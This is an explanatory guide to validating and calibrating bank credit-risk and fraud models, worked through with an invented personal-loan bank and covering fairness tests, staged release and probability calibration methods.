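The statisticians David Hand and William Henley concluded in *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993) that reject inference methods can't be relied on without further information or assumptions that the data can't confirm. Jonathan Crook and John Banasik (2004) later studied a lender that had accepted almost everyone, so they could check the methods against real outcomes. They found little or no benefit.

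A bank that assigns applications to its underwriters at random can learn something about a model's performance from differences in how lenient they are. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. Suppose the most lenient underwriter approved 2,550 of 3,000 applications. The team has the model refuse the 450 of those it rates riskiest, which leaves 2,100. The team then compares the default rate on these loans with the rate for a stricter underwriter who approved 2,100 of 3,000. This compares the model fairly with the stricter underwriter, but it can't show whether applicants refused by even the most lenient underwriter would have repaid.

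To learn about those people, the bank has to lend to some of them. If it approved 400 of the 4,000 at random, it would expect to lose £390 on each, or £156,000 in total. In return, it would learn their default rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. It should leave out anyone who clearly couldn't afford the repayments, because a default harms the borrower as well. A cheaper option is to block the system from approving applicants with two missed payments and keep sending them to underwriters, who can phone them.

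### Comparing the model with a simple scorecard

A traditional scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Developers usually fit it with logistic regression, which the ECB doesn't class as machine learning. The ECB expects banks to avoid needless complexity by weighing it against the gain in performance, and to give more justification if they use many inputs. Banks should also ask business experts whether each input makes economic sense.

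The invented bank has 42,000 loans from the first half of 2024 that neither model was trained on. It uses each model to pick out the riskiest 10%, or 4,200. The scorecard's picks include 700 borrowers who later defaulted, and the complex model's include 750. The bank grants 84,000 loans a year, so the complex model would replace about 100 defaults a year with good loans. As calculated earlier, that is worth £660,000.

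The complex model's gain of 50 defaults is uncertain. Most of the defaulters appear on both lists, so the comparison depends on those that only one model found. If the complex model alone found 130 and the scorecard alone found 80, the standard error of the difference is √(130 + 80), or about 14.5. The 95% range for the gain is then about 22 to 78 defaults in half a year, worth roughly £290,000 to £1 million a year. If validating and explaining the complex model costs an extra £150,000 a year, the bank can justify using it, because even the low end of the range exceeds that cost.

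Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that the advantage of sophisticated methods over simple ones is often small, and that changes in the population and arbitrary definitions of the target can outweigh it. The team can check how robust the complex model's gain is by repeating the comparison on loans from another period. It should also retrain that model with different random numbers and settings, as the ECB expects validators to do.

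Developers can also make a complex model easier to check without giving it up. For example, they can constrain it so that the estimated risk never falls as missed payments increase. If the constrained model misses only a few of the 50 extra defaulters, the bank should accept the loss.

### Tests in unfamiliar conditions

The most basic test is to run the model on loans from a later period than its training loans. These give a better idea of what will happen after launch than a random tenth set aside from the developers' loans, which would come from the same years as the training loans, with the same interest rates and unemployment. The ECB expects validators to look closely at both kinds of test. It also points out that models look too good on their own training loans, where they understate the risk of apparently safe borrowers and overstate that of risky ones.

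Recent data may not include a recession, so the team has to simulate bad conditions or use data from an older downturn. It could cut every applicant's income by 10% and add £100 a month to their existing repayments, then check that estimated defaults rise and that the ranking of applicants stays sensible. If the bank still has records of loans from 2008, it can test the model on those, though lending has changed a great deal since then.

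Subgroup tests check whether the model serves some groups badly, such as the self-employed or recent immigrants with short credit histories. These groups can be small, which makes the results more subject to chance. If 800 of the test loans went to self-employed borrowers and the model predicted 40 defaults, chance alone could put the actual number anywhere from about 28 to 52. A team that tests 40 subgroups should expect about two to fall outside their ranges by chance, so it should retest any such subgroups on new loans before it demands a change.

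The team tests the system on deliberately damaged data. It multiplies debts by 100 as if the bureau had switched to pence, leaves out the bureau record, or adds a zero to the caretaker's income. The system should refer most of these applications to a person, since any score would be meaningless. The image classifiers described earlier showed that two versions of a model can perform equally well on ordinary data but very differently on damaged data, so the team must test the exact version that the bank will launch.

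The team should also rebuild the model from its documentation, because if the validators can't reproduce it, they can't be sure which model they tested. The ECB wants banks to store the random seeds (the numbers that start any random process in training) and sometimes the order of the training records, because both can change the result.

### Unfair effects and the search for alternatives

A model can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input, because other inputs carry much the same information. Suppose the invented bank's model approves 75% of men and 63% of women, a ratio of 0.84. Part of the gap comes from an input that counts years of unbroken employment, which lowers the scores of people who took time off to look after children.

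American lawyers call an unjustified gap of this kind disparate impact. The lender must first show that the model serves a legitimate business need. Even then, it may be liable if another model would meet the need with less discrimination. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order didn't remove state laws. Britain's Equality Act has a similar test for indirect discrimination, under which the bank must show that its method is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

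To search for alternatives, developers train many versions of the model. They drop or replace inputs, change the settings, or add a penalty for unequal approval rates, and compare each version's fairness and performance. They need to choose a definition of fairness first. McKinsey lists four, including equal approval rates across groups and equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay. A model can meet one definition and fail another if default rates differ between the groups.

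The best-documented search of this kind concerned Upstart, an American company whose model makes loan decisions for partner banks. In December 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center signed an agreement with Upstart appointing the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor. The firm would test the model for unequal effects and look for less discriminatory alternatives "that maintain the Model's predictiveness". That year the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also required Upstart to report significant model changes in advance, test accuracy and adverse effects by group, and research fairer models.

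Relman Colfax, the monitor, found no evidence that any input was a close stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, but did find lower approval rates for Black applicants. According to Protect Borrowers (2024), it found no disparities in pricing. It also identified an alternative model that would probably have been viable and reduced the gap in approvals. By then Upstart had updated the model under test, so in September 2022 Relman Colfax recommended that Upstart apply the method used to find the alternative to its current and future models, and didn't ask it to adopt the alternative itself.

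Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the proposed alternative because it would reduce the model's accuracy too much. Upstart offered its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate. When the monitorship ended in March 2024, the two sides still disagreed about how to judge whether an alternative performs comparably.

Relman Colfax argued that nobody knows exactly how any model will perform, so the comparison should allow for a range of uncertainty. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* shows that the monitor objected to a rule requiring an alternative to match the existing model exactly on a chosen measure, however uncertain that measure is. Upstart's concern is also reasonable, since a small loss of accuracy is expensive for a lender that makes many loans.

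The invented bank's own figures give some support to each side of the dispute. Its developers replace one of the model's inputs, years of unbroken employment, with a measure of how steady an applicant's recent income has been. The new version approves 73% of men and 66% of women, which raises the ratio of women's approval rate to men's to 0.90. In the test on 42,000 loans, it finds 735 defaulters, compared with 750 for the first version. The best estimate of the added cost to the bank is about £200,000 a year, with a 95% range from a saving of £160,000 to a cost of £550,000.

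The range for the fairer model's cost includes zero, so the bank can prove neither that the model costs nothing nor that it is worse. The bank would therefore reject the model if it required proof of no cost, but accept it if it required proof that the model was worse before rejecting it. The second rule is also flawed, because a bank with very little test data could never show that any model was worse than another. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a gentler drug works nearly as well as a standard one, so they set the largest acceptable loss before the trial. The invented bank could likewise decide before the search that it will accept a best-estimate cost of up to £250,000 a year for an improvement of at least 0.05 in the ratio. The fairer model would then pass. Someone could argue for a different limit, but setting it beforehand prevents the bank from choosing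 it to get the answer it wanted.

Testing for ethnic bias is harder because British lenders rarely record ethnicity. American lenders often estimate it from surnames and addresses, but errors in those estimates make the results less reliable. The Jersey financial regulator's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (JFSC, 2026) applies existing duties to AI without adding new ones, and includes a biased lending model among its worked scenarios.

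### Models from suppliers

The Federal Reserve recognizes in its guidance that a bank buying a model may not receive the code, the data or the method. The bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and validate it itself or through an outside party. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the British regulator sees a risk of firms depending too heavily on their suppliers.

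A bank can do much of its testing without seeing inside a supplier's model. It can send the supplier several thousand old applications, with the outcomes removed, and compare the model's scores with the actual outcomes. It can also send the damaged applications from the fifth step, and run its own scorecard as a challenger. The results could be misleading if the supplier trained its model on credit-bureau records that include the same loans. The bank should therefore ask for the date of the latest training data and use only loans whose outcomes became known after that date.

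The contract matters as much as the tests. Upstart's update shows how a supplier can replace a model before a reviewer has finished assessing it. The contract should give the bank the right to keep the version it tested, enough notice of changes to test them, and logs of every score. A supplier may have good reasons to protect its formula, but it has much less reason to hide the date of its training data or change the model without warning, and the team should refuse a supplier that insists on either.

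### What underwriters corrected without telling anyone

Even a good model can fail once it is part of a working system. McKinsey describes an American bank that spent heavily on a deep-learning model for payment fraud and then found it was too slow for live use. A trial of the whole system would cover speed, the policy rules, the offer or refusal letter, and the fallback process that takes over if the bank suspends the system.

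The team also needs to know what underwriters fix as they work. The invented bank asks its 40 underwriters to log every correction for four weeks. They handle about 9,200 applications and correct 276, or 3%.

| Correction | Applications in four weeks | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in income or debts | 120 | A rule refers figures that don't match the payslip or bank statement |
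| Credit record of another person with a similar name | 70 | The system matches date of birth and past addresses, and refers doubtful matches |
| Out-of-date address | 50 | The application form asks the customer to confirm it |
| Suspected duplicate or linked applications | 36 | A daily search for shared phone numbers and employers, which a person reads |

At this rate, underwriters correct about 3,600 applications a year. The corrections also affect the tests, because the bank's archive contains the corrected figures. The model learned from those figures and did well on them, but after launch it will receive what customers typed. The team should repeat the main tests on applications as they arrived. If the bank overwrote the original figures, it will have to collect new uncorrected figures before launch.

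### Parallel running

In parallel running, underwriters continue to decide every application, and the system decides the same applications without its decisions taking effect. The underwriters shouldn't see the system's decisions, since they might follow them.

Suppose the invented bank does this for three months, with 30,000 applications. The system and the underwriters disagree on 3,600. Senior underwriters review a random 300 of these without knowing which decision was the system's. They agree with the underwriter in 140 cases and with the system in 110, and cannot decide in the other 50. In 90 of the 140, the underwriter had information from a phone call or a document that the system didn't have. The bank can look for what those 90 applications have in common and have people review similar ones after launch.

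Parallel running is good at finding data errors, missing rules and information the system lacks. It can't show whether the system's loans will be profitable, because the bank must wait two years to see two-year outcomes, and it never sees outcomes for applicants whom the underwriters refuse.

### Staged release

After parallel running, the bank can release the system in stages and reduce human review as evidence accumulates.

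| Stage | Who decides | Conditions for starting | Conditions for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Underwriters decide everything | The design has passed all eight steps, and developers have frozen the version | Three months and 30,000 applications; the team can explain every recurring disagreement; four weeks without a serious fault |
| Full review | The system proposes and an underwriter approves each decision | Parallel running is complete, and the bank can plant test errors safely | Underwriters find at least 70% of planted errors; second reviewers who don't see the proposals disagree with fewer than 2% of those in clear cases |
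| Split release | The system decides a random half of clear cases; underwriters decide the rest | A named person can suspend the system the same day, and staff have rehearsed the fallback | 10,000 loans in each half; missed first payments less than 0.3 percentage points higher in the system's half |
| Sampled review | The system decides clear cases; underwriters decide doubtful ones and check a random 5% of the rest | The bank has kept enough underwriters to return to the previous stage | None, but the bank goes back a stage if more than 2% of the sample are wrong |

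The split release lasts about four months, long enough to make 10,000 loans in each half. If 1.0% of the underwriters' borrowers and 1.3% of the system's miss their first payment, that many loans are barely enough to distinguish the difference from chance. The split is random because giving the system the easiest half would make the comparison unfair.

A staged release costs money because the bank pays nearly all its underwriters for most of a year after the model is ready. Managers who have promised a £3 million saving will want to skip a stage. The Federal Reserve's guidance accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, but a delayed saving is a poor example of such a need. Even when the need is urgent, the guidance accepts early use only if the bank explains the model's limitations to the people concerned and controls its use, for example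 by restricting it or monitoring it more closely.

The FCA helps firms through a similar process in AI Live Testing. It planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms, with work starting in October 2025, and expects to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, *FS25/5*). Until then, banks have little public evidence about which conditions for moving between stages work best.

### The approval record

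The team puts its conclusions on one page, which the owner signs before parallel running begins. A manager who has never met the developers should be able to tell from it what the bank approved, what evidence supported the decision, and what would reopen it.

| Item | Entry for the personal-loan system |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of personal lending |
| Version | Income-stability version, built in-house and frozen; credit-bureau data from a supplier |
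| Permitted use | Approve, decline or refer applications for unsecured personal loans of £1,000 to £12,000 |
| Forbidden uses | Marketing, credit limits, collections and business loans |
| Target | 90 days of arrears at any time in the two-year loan |
| Training data | Loans granted before 2024; pandemic loans left out because payment holidays hid arrears |
| Refused applicants | No reliable outcomes, so the system must refer anyone with two or more missed payments |
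| Gain over scorecard | 35 more defaulters found in 42,000 later loans; best estimate £460,000 a year, range £90,000 to £830,000; extra running cost £150,000 |
| Hard tests | Passed on later loans and reduced incomes; refers applications with missing or implausible bureau data |
| Fairness | Approves 66% of women and 73% of men, a ratio of 0.90, up from 0.84; costs about £200,000 a year against a limit of £250,000 |
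| Known weaknesses | No test in a recession; few self-employed borrowers; ethnicity not tested; the gain may not cover the extra cost |
| Replacements for underwriters' corrections | Three new checks and a changed form, all tested on applications as customers submitted them |
| Level of review | Underwriters decide doubtful cases and check 5% of the rest, after the three earlier stages |
| Decision | Approved for parallel running only; each later stage needs a new signature from the model-risk team |
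| Reasons to reopen | A new version, bureau or sales channel; larger loans; any forbidden use; a return to an earlier stage |
| Signatures | Head of personal lending; head of model risk |

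## Calibrating scores into probabilities

The invented bank's model-risk team knows that the personal-loan model finds risky borrowers better than a scorecard does, but not yet whether an applicant with a score of 8% has an 8% chance of default. In the design review, the team took the 10% of 42,000 loans with the highest scores and counted how many defaulted. It would have picked the same loans if every score had been half as large, so the review didn't test whether the scores were accurate probabilities. They need to be accurate once the system compares them with a fixed cut-off.

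### Ranking well and still being wrong

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Let *S* be the score, and let *Y* be 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. Calibration means that

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*, for every score *s*

Of all the applicants who score 8%, for example, 8% should default.

The usual measure of ranking ability is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that scored every future defaulter at 2% and everyone else at 1% would have an AUC of 1, but all its probabilities would be wrong.

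A model can also be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between applicants, for example if 3.4% of borrowers default and it gives everyone a score of 3.4%. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 models on many datasets, and a baseline that always predicted the average beat the other 20 on one calibration measure. A bank therefore has to check both a model's calibration and how well it distinguishes between applicants.

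### What a wrong probability costs

With the bank's £600 gain on a repaid loan and £6,000 loss on a default, a loan with an 8% chance of default earns, on average,

0.92 × £600 − 0.08 × £6,000 = £72

If the true chance is 12%, the bank loses £192 on average, as calculated in the design review.

The system approves all 5,000 such loans a year because their predicted default rate of 8% is below the bank's break-even rate of about 9%. The bank expects to make £360,000 on them but loses £960,000, nearly a third of what it saves by no longer reviewing every application.

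Underwriters can work with a badly calibrated score, because after seeing enough loans go bad they may learn to treat an 8% from this model as a warning. That protection is unreliable, since the participants in Green and Chen's experiment couldn't judge how accurate their model was. But a fixed cut-off includes no such correction, and applies the same error to every loan. The bank may also use the score to set interest rates and decide how much to put aside for losses, so one error can distort several decisions.

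### Comparing scores with outcomes

The simplest check is a reliability table. The team sorts the 42,000 test loans into bands by score, then compares predicted and actual defaults in each band.

| Score | Loans | Average score | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | 28,000 | 2.0% | 560 | 244 | 0.9% |
| 3% to 5% | 6,000 | 4.0% | 240 | 196 | 3.3% |
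| 5% to 7% | 3,800 | 6.0% | 228 | 268 | 7.1% |
| 7% to 9% | 2,500 | 8.0% | 200 | 300 | 12.0% |
| Over 9% | 1,700 | 12.4% | 211 | 435 | 25.6% |
| All | 42,000 | 3.4% | 1,439 | 1,443 | 3.4% |

The totals agree almost exactly, so a manager looking only at them would see no problem. But the scores bunch too closely around the average, which makes safe borrowers look riskier than they are and risky ones look safer. Developers can cause this by restraining a model too heavily to stop it memorising its examples. Liu (2026) notes in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that boosted models more often have the opposite fault of producing scores that are too extreme.

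Chance can't easily explain the result for the 7% to 9% band. With 2,500 loans, the 95% range for its default rate is about 10.7% to 13.3%, which is entirely above the break-even rate.

### The Brier score

The Brier score summarises the quality of a model's probabilities in one number, the average squared gap between each probability *p* and the outcome *y*:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

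A lower Brier score is better. For the 2,500 loans in the 7% to 9% band, scores of 8% give a Brier score of 0.1072, and scores of 12% would have given 0.1056. The two Brier scores differ by only 1.5%, although the gap between 8% and 12% separates a profitable group of loans from an unprofitable one.

The Brier score is also hard to interpret when defaults are rare, because even a useless forecast scores close to zero. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a collection of papers by experts from central banks and supervisors, therefore recommends comparing it with the score from assigning every borrower the average default rate.

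*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) trained a boosted model on loans that the American company Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. The raw model had a Brier score of 0.216. A forecast that gave every loan the 2018 default rate of 15.8% would have scored 0.133, so the raw probabilities were less accurate than this constant forecast, even though the model ranked borrowers moderately well (an AUC of 0.71). Calibration lowered the Brier score to 0.127, about 4% better than the constant forecast.

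In fraud detection, an overall calibration score can hide errors in the cases that matter most. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cites work by Wallace and Dahabreh, who found that models can give rare cases probabilities that are too low even when overall calibration looks good. They proposed calculating the Brier score separately for the rare and common outcomes.

### Expected calibration error

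Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between scores and outcomes across the bands of a reliability table, with larger bands counting for more:

ECE = Σ (loans in band / all loans) × |actual default rate − average score|

In the table above, the gaps between predicted and actual defaults add up to 724, and 724 / 42,000 gives an ECE of 1.7 percentage points. With the same model, merging the four lowest bands would reduce the ECE to 1.1 points, and using a single band for all the loans would reduce it to 0.01 points, because errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

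Researchers often use ten bands of equal width, as Liu did. This works badly for loans because everyone with a score below 10% would fall into one band. Very narrow bands, however, hold too few borrowers to measure default rates reliably. If a band holds 100 borrowers who each have exactly a 4% chance of default, luck alone will typically produce a gap of about 1.6 percentage points between the predicted and actual default rates, so a perfect model will appear to have a calibration error.

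*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) examines how much estimates of calibration error depend on the number of bands and how they are formed, and suggests that the E in ECE should stand for "estimated". Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number of bands that minimises the bias, for bands of equal width and for bands with equal numbers of cases. *V-ECE* (2026) treats bands as one way to estimate the true default rate at each score. It shows that an estimate of the average absolute gap between scores and true default rates can be exact if the method correctly identifies which scores are too high and which are too low.

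A bank should set its bands before it sees the results, and make them narrow near the cut-off, where an error of a few points changes decisions. It should also report the whole table, because a single ECE doesn't show which borrowers the model gets wrong.

### Testing one risk grade at a time

Banks often sort borrowers into risk grades and give each grade one probability of default. A binomial test checks whether a grade had more defaults than luck would explain. For a grade with *n* loans and a stated probability *p*, the test fails if the observed default rate exceeds roughly

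*p* + *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *z* is 2.33 for a test that wrongly fails a correct grade 1% of the time. If the invented bank treats the 7% to 9% band as a grade, the limit is about 9.3%, or 232 defaults. The actual number was 300, so the grade fails.

The formula assumes that borrowers default independently, but a recession hurts many of them at once. In an example from the Basel Committee's papers, 1,000 loans each have a 5% chance of default. A model fails the test at 68 defaults if they are independent, but only at 128 if the values of borrowers' assets have a 5% correlation. The same correlation raises the invented bank's limit from 232 defaults to about 455, so a bad year could explain all 300 defaults.

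The rest of the reliability table makes a bad year an unlikely explanation. A bad year should raise defaults in every band, but the safest borrowers defaulted less than half as often as the model predicted. The team should therefore read the bands together rather than test each one separately.

Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, applied the binomial test to 45 European banks' estimates of default probability for loans to small and medium-sized companies between 2017 and 2024. Grades holding 16.7% of the lending failed the simple test. When the test allowed for correlation between borrowers and across years, the share fell to about 3%. The data covered whole classes of loans rather than individual models, so good and bad models within one bank may have offset each other.

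The test can also be too sensitive. In one grade with 9,493 borrowers and about €29 billion of loans, banks' estimates implied a default rate of 1.54% and the actual rate was 1.75%. The grade failed, but would have passed if the estimate had been 0.036 percentage points higher. Casellina and colleagues therefore also calculated how correcting the failures would affect capital. The banks' combined Tier 1 ratio, a measure of capital relative to risk, would have fallen by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points.

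### Three ways to correct the scores

A bank can usually correct a model's probabilities without retraining the model. Using loans that were not used to train the model, the bank fits a formula that relates scores to observed default rates, then applies it to every new score.

| Method | Corrected probability | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 1 / (1 + e^(γ*x* + δ)), where *x* is the model's raw output | Little, because it fits two numbers | Wrong if the true relation has another shape |
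| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never falls as the score rises | A lot, especially of the rarer outcome | Fits steps to chance patterns in small samples |
| Beta calibration | 1 / (1 + (1 − *s*)^*b* / (e^*c* *s*^*a*)), where *s* is a probability | Fairly little, because it fits three numbers | Still assumes a particular family of shapes |

The parameters of Platt scaling and beta calibration are set by minimising the same penalty used to train the model. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains that the methods' success depends on assumptions about how scores are distributed among defaulters and among those who repay.

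A boosted model's raw output is normally the logarithm of the odds, *x* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), where *s* is the score. For the invented bank, Platt scaling gives γ = −1.90 and δ = −2.64. A score of 8% gives *x* = −2.44 and a corrected probability of about 12%. A score of 2% becomes 0.9%, and 12.4% becomes about 25.5%. The applicants stay in the same order.

Isotonic regression sorts loans by score and merges neighbouring groups whose default rates are in the wrong order. For example, three groups of 100 loans, from the safest scores to the riskiest, might have 4, 9 and 7 defaults. The third group should be riskier than the second, so the method merges those two and gives both a probability of 8%. Applicants in a merged group all get the same probability, so the bank can lose some of the ranking. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) warns that the method's flexibility leads to overfitting when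 the calibration sample is small. At the invented bank, a sample of 1,000 loans would contain only about 34 defaults.

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) proposed beta calibration as an improvement on Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve and suits scores that are normally distributed within each outcome. Beta calibration leaves the scores unchanged when its parameters *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, so it needn't damage a model that is already calibrated. Platt scaling can also leave scores unchanged when applied to the log odds, but not when applied directly to probabilities.

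### Whether to correct at all

Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five corrections on their 21 models. Beta calibration reduced the training penalty on new data 67% of the time, and by 13.7% on average. Venn–Abers prediction reduced it 63% of the time, and by 14.2% on average. This method fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the outcome were yes and once as if it were no. Platt scaling reduced the penalty only about half the time, and isotonic regression increased it slightly on average.

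The corrections often harmed the strongest models, including the boosting program CatBoost. Part of the harm may have come from training the models on less data, because the researchers had to hold some back to fit the corrections. They also split their data at random, whereas a bank has to apply a correction to later applicants.

Some credit models need little correction. A calibration slope measures how far a correction has to stretch or compress the scores, and a slope of 1 means not at all. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* reports slopes of 1.00 to 1.02 on one dataset and 0.91 to 1.08 on another, and Platt scaling didn't bring them closer to 1. The invented bank's slope is 1.90, so it has much more to gain from correction.

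Platt scaling also cut the ECE of Tiwari's model, from 28.6 percentage points to 5.9. The raw scores were probably so far off because Tiwari gave defaults extra weight during training to make up for their rarity. Some of the remaining error may reflect a change in the loans, since 23.1% of those from 2017 defaulted but only 15.8% of those from 2018. The 2018 figure is doubtful, though, because Tiwari counted only loans that had ended in full repayment or a write-off, which left out recent loans that were still running.

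The invented bank fits its correction on half the test loans and checks it on the other half. All of these loans went to people underwriters were willing to lend to, so even a correction that passes the check may not hold for applicants they would have refused. This is another reason to keep referring people with two or more missed payments.

### When fraud training leaves out most honest payments

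Fraud is so rare that developers often train a model on all the fraudulent payments but only a small random share of the legitimate ones. This makes training faster and stops the model from learning to label every payment legitimate. It also makes fraud far more common in the training data than in real payments. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, studied the resulting bias in the model's probability estimates and how to correct it.

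Take *N* payments that look alike to the model, with a true chance of fraud *p*. They include *pN* fraudulent payments and (1 − *p*)*N* legitimate ones. If the developers keep all the fraud but only a share β of the legitimate payments, the training data contain *pN* and β(1 − *p*)*N*. A model that learns these data perfectly will give a score of

*s* = *p* / (*p* + β(1 − *p*))

Multiplying out gives *sp* + β*s* − β*sp* = *p*. Collecting the terms in *p* then gives

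*p* = β*s* / (β*s* − *s* + 1)

If the developers keep 1% of legitimate payments, β is 0.01. A score of 50% then means

*p* = 0.005 / (0.005 − 0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. A score of 90% means about 8%, and the score has to reach 99% before the payment is about as likely to be fraudulent as not. A bank that took the scores literally and held every payment at 50% would, at that score, hold about 99 honest payments for each fraudulent one.

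*Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) shows that the correction can give poorly calibrated results for random forests. Platt scaling isn't always a safe substitute. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, conclude that it may be appropriate if it would have worked on the same model trained with all the data.

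Liu measured how much discarding cases harmed calibration on five public datasets, one of which covered about 1,000 German borrowers. On the German data, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 9.3 to 18.1 percentage points. Across all five, it rose from 5.2 to 18.6 points, while the F1 score, a common measure of how well a model finds the rarer outcome, improved slightly. A developer who watched only the F1 score would have thought discarding cases had helped. In the most unbalanced dataset, most of the harm came from having only about 50 training cases left. None of the five datasets concerned fraud, where banks usually have far more cases.

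Another approach, SMOTE, creates extra rare cases by blending real ones. It raised ECE only to 6.1 points, and Platt scaling then brought it down to 2.1. The formula above doesn't repair the scores after SMOTE, because blending changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are. Liu also found that giving rare cases extra weight did little harm on average, though it seems to have done more in Tiwari's model. A bank should therefore check calibration on data with the real proportion of fraud, whichever method its developers used.

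### Recent data or a full economic cycle

Default rates rise and fall with the economy, so the bank has to decide which years its probabilities should describe. The Basel Committee notes in its papers that the chance of default over the coming year tends to be below the long-run average in good times and above it in bad times. A model calibrated to the long-run average will therefore look wrong in most individual years, even if it is working as intended.

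To move from one average default rate to another, banks often adjust the odds:

new odds = old odds × [*q* / (1 − *q*)] / [*r* / (1 − *r*)]

Here *r* is the old average and *q* is the new one. If the invented bank's recent default rate is 3.4% and its average over a full cycle is 4.5%, the adjustment multiplies the odds by about 1.34. This raises an applicant's calibrated probability of default from 8% to 10.4%, and a loan that looked profitable before the adjustment no longer looks profitable.

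The adjustment assumes that the proportion of defaulters has changed, but that defaulters as a group still look the same, as do those who repay. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) shows that the adjustment leaves the AUC unchanged under that assumption, but that other adjustments can reach the same average. For instance, multiplying every probability by 4.5 / 3.4 is simpler, but would turn 80% into 106%. The target average doesn't determine which applicants' probabilities should rise most, so the bank has to justify its method as well as its target.

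European supervisors want the models that set capital requirements to be calibrated to long-run averages. The consultancy Zanders reports that the ECB's guide uses a reference period of January 2008 to December 2018, which includes the financial crisis. The invented bank cares more about the next two years when it makes a two-year personal loan. It can keep one ranking of applicants and calibrate it twice, to recent conditions for lending and to the full economic cycle for capital, as long as it clearly labels the two sets of probabilities.

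### Margins of prudence

Banks also add margins to their capital estimates to allow for weak data. According to Zanders, a bank whose data history is too short must adjust its estimate and add such a margin. Casellina and colleagues found that banks' estimated probabilities of default were, on average, 1.5 times the actual default rates. Part of that gap may be because the estimates describe long-run averages, while the actual rates came from good years.

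Overestimating risk to be prudent costs more in lending decisions. A loan with a 7% chance of default earns the invented bank £138 on average. If the bank multiplies that probability by 1.5, it gets 10.5% and refuses the applicant. On 5,000 such applicants a year, it would give up £690,000 and refuse 4,650 people who would have repaid. It is better to calibrate to the most likely default rate and add caution openly when setting the cut-off, so that managers can see what the caution costs. Otherwise, the developers, the model-risk team and the head of lending may each add a margin without knowing that the others have done the same.

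### Recalibrating or rebuilding

If the model still ranks applicants well but its probabilities no longer match actual outcome rates, the bank can recalibrate it, which takes days and leaves most of the earlier validation in place. If the ranking has weakened, the bank needs a new model, because stretching or shifting the scores doesn't change the order of the applicants.

The bank can't tell which kind of problem it has from a change in the average default rate alone. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats such a change as one of several possible causes of bad probabilities and tests whether it fits the errors. The invented bank could apply the odds adjustment above and make a new reliability table. If the probabilities in some bands are still wrong, something other than the average has changed.

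A new definition of default can also call for either remedy. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the ECB's guides, says that banks must adjust past data that no longer match the definition, and review the model if it has become worse at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. The ECB (2026) announced in March that it would speed up approval of changes to banks' internal credit models by assessing the changes after they are made instead of before, with safeguards. This makes it easier to fix a known error quickly, but leaves the bank's own validators to do more of the checking before a change is made.

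### Calibration by group

A model can be calibrated overall but wrong about one group. Suppose women with a score of 10% default only 8% of the time. The bank would refuse them, although their loans would earn £72 each on average. The team should therefore make a reliability table for each group that is large enough.

A separate correction for women would calibrate their scores, but two applicants with identical files would then get different scores because of their sex, which discrimination law in Britain and the United States generally forbids. The bank should instead look for the input that causes the error, such as years of unbroken employment.

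Even scores that are equally well calibrated for two groups will usually produce different error rates. In this example, the model gives only two scores, 5% and 20%, which are correct for both groups, and the bank refuses everyone with a score of 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 5% | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants scoring 20% | 200 | 600 |
| Would default | 80 (8%) | 140 (14%) |
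| Refused, of those who would have repaid | 160 of 920 (17%) | 480 of 860 (56%) |
| Approved, of those who will default | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |

A good customer in group B is more than three times as likely to be refused as one in group A, although a score of 20% means the same thing in each group.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that a better model can't generally remove this kind of conflict. In a group where a share *r* defaults, let *x* be the average score of those who repay and *y* the average score of those who default. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of defaults, so

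(1 − *r*)*x* + *ry* = *r*, and therefore *x* / (1 − *y*) = *r* / (1 − *r*)

Treating the groups' good customers alike, and their defaulters alike, would require the same *x* and *y* in both groups. When the groups have different default rates, the right-hand side differs between them, so only a perfect model, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, can meet this requirement. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result in 2017 for error rates in yes-or-no decisions.

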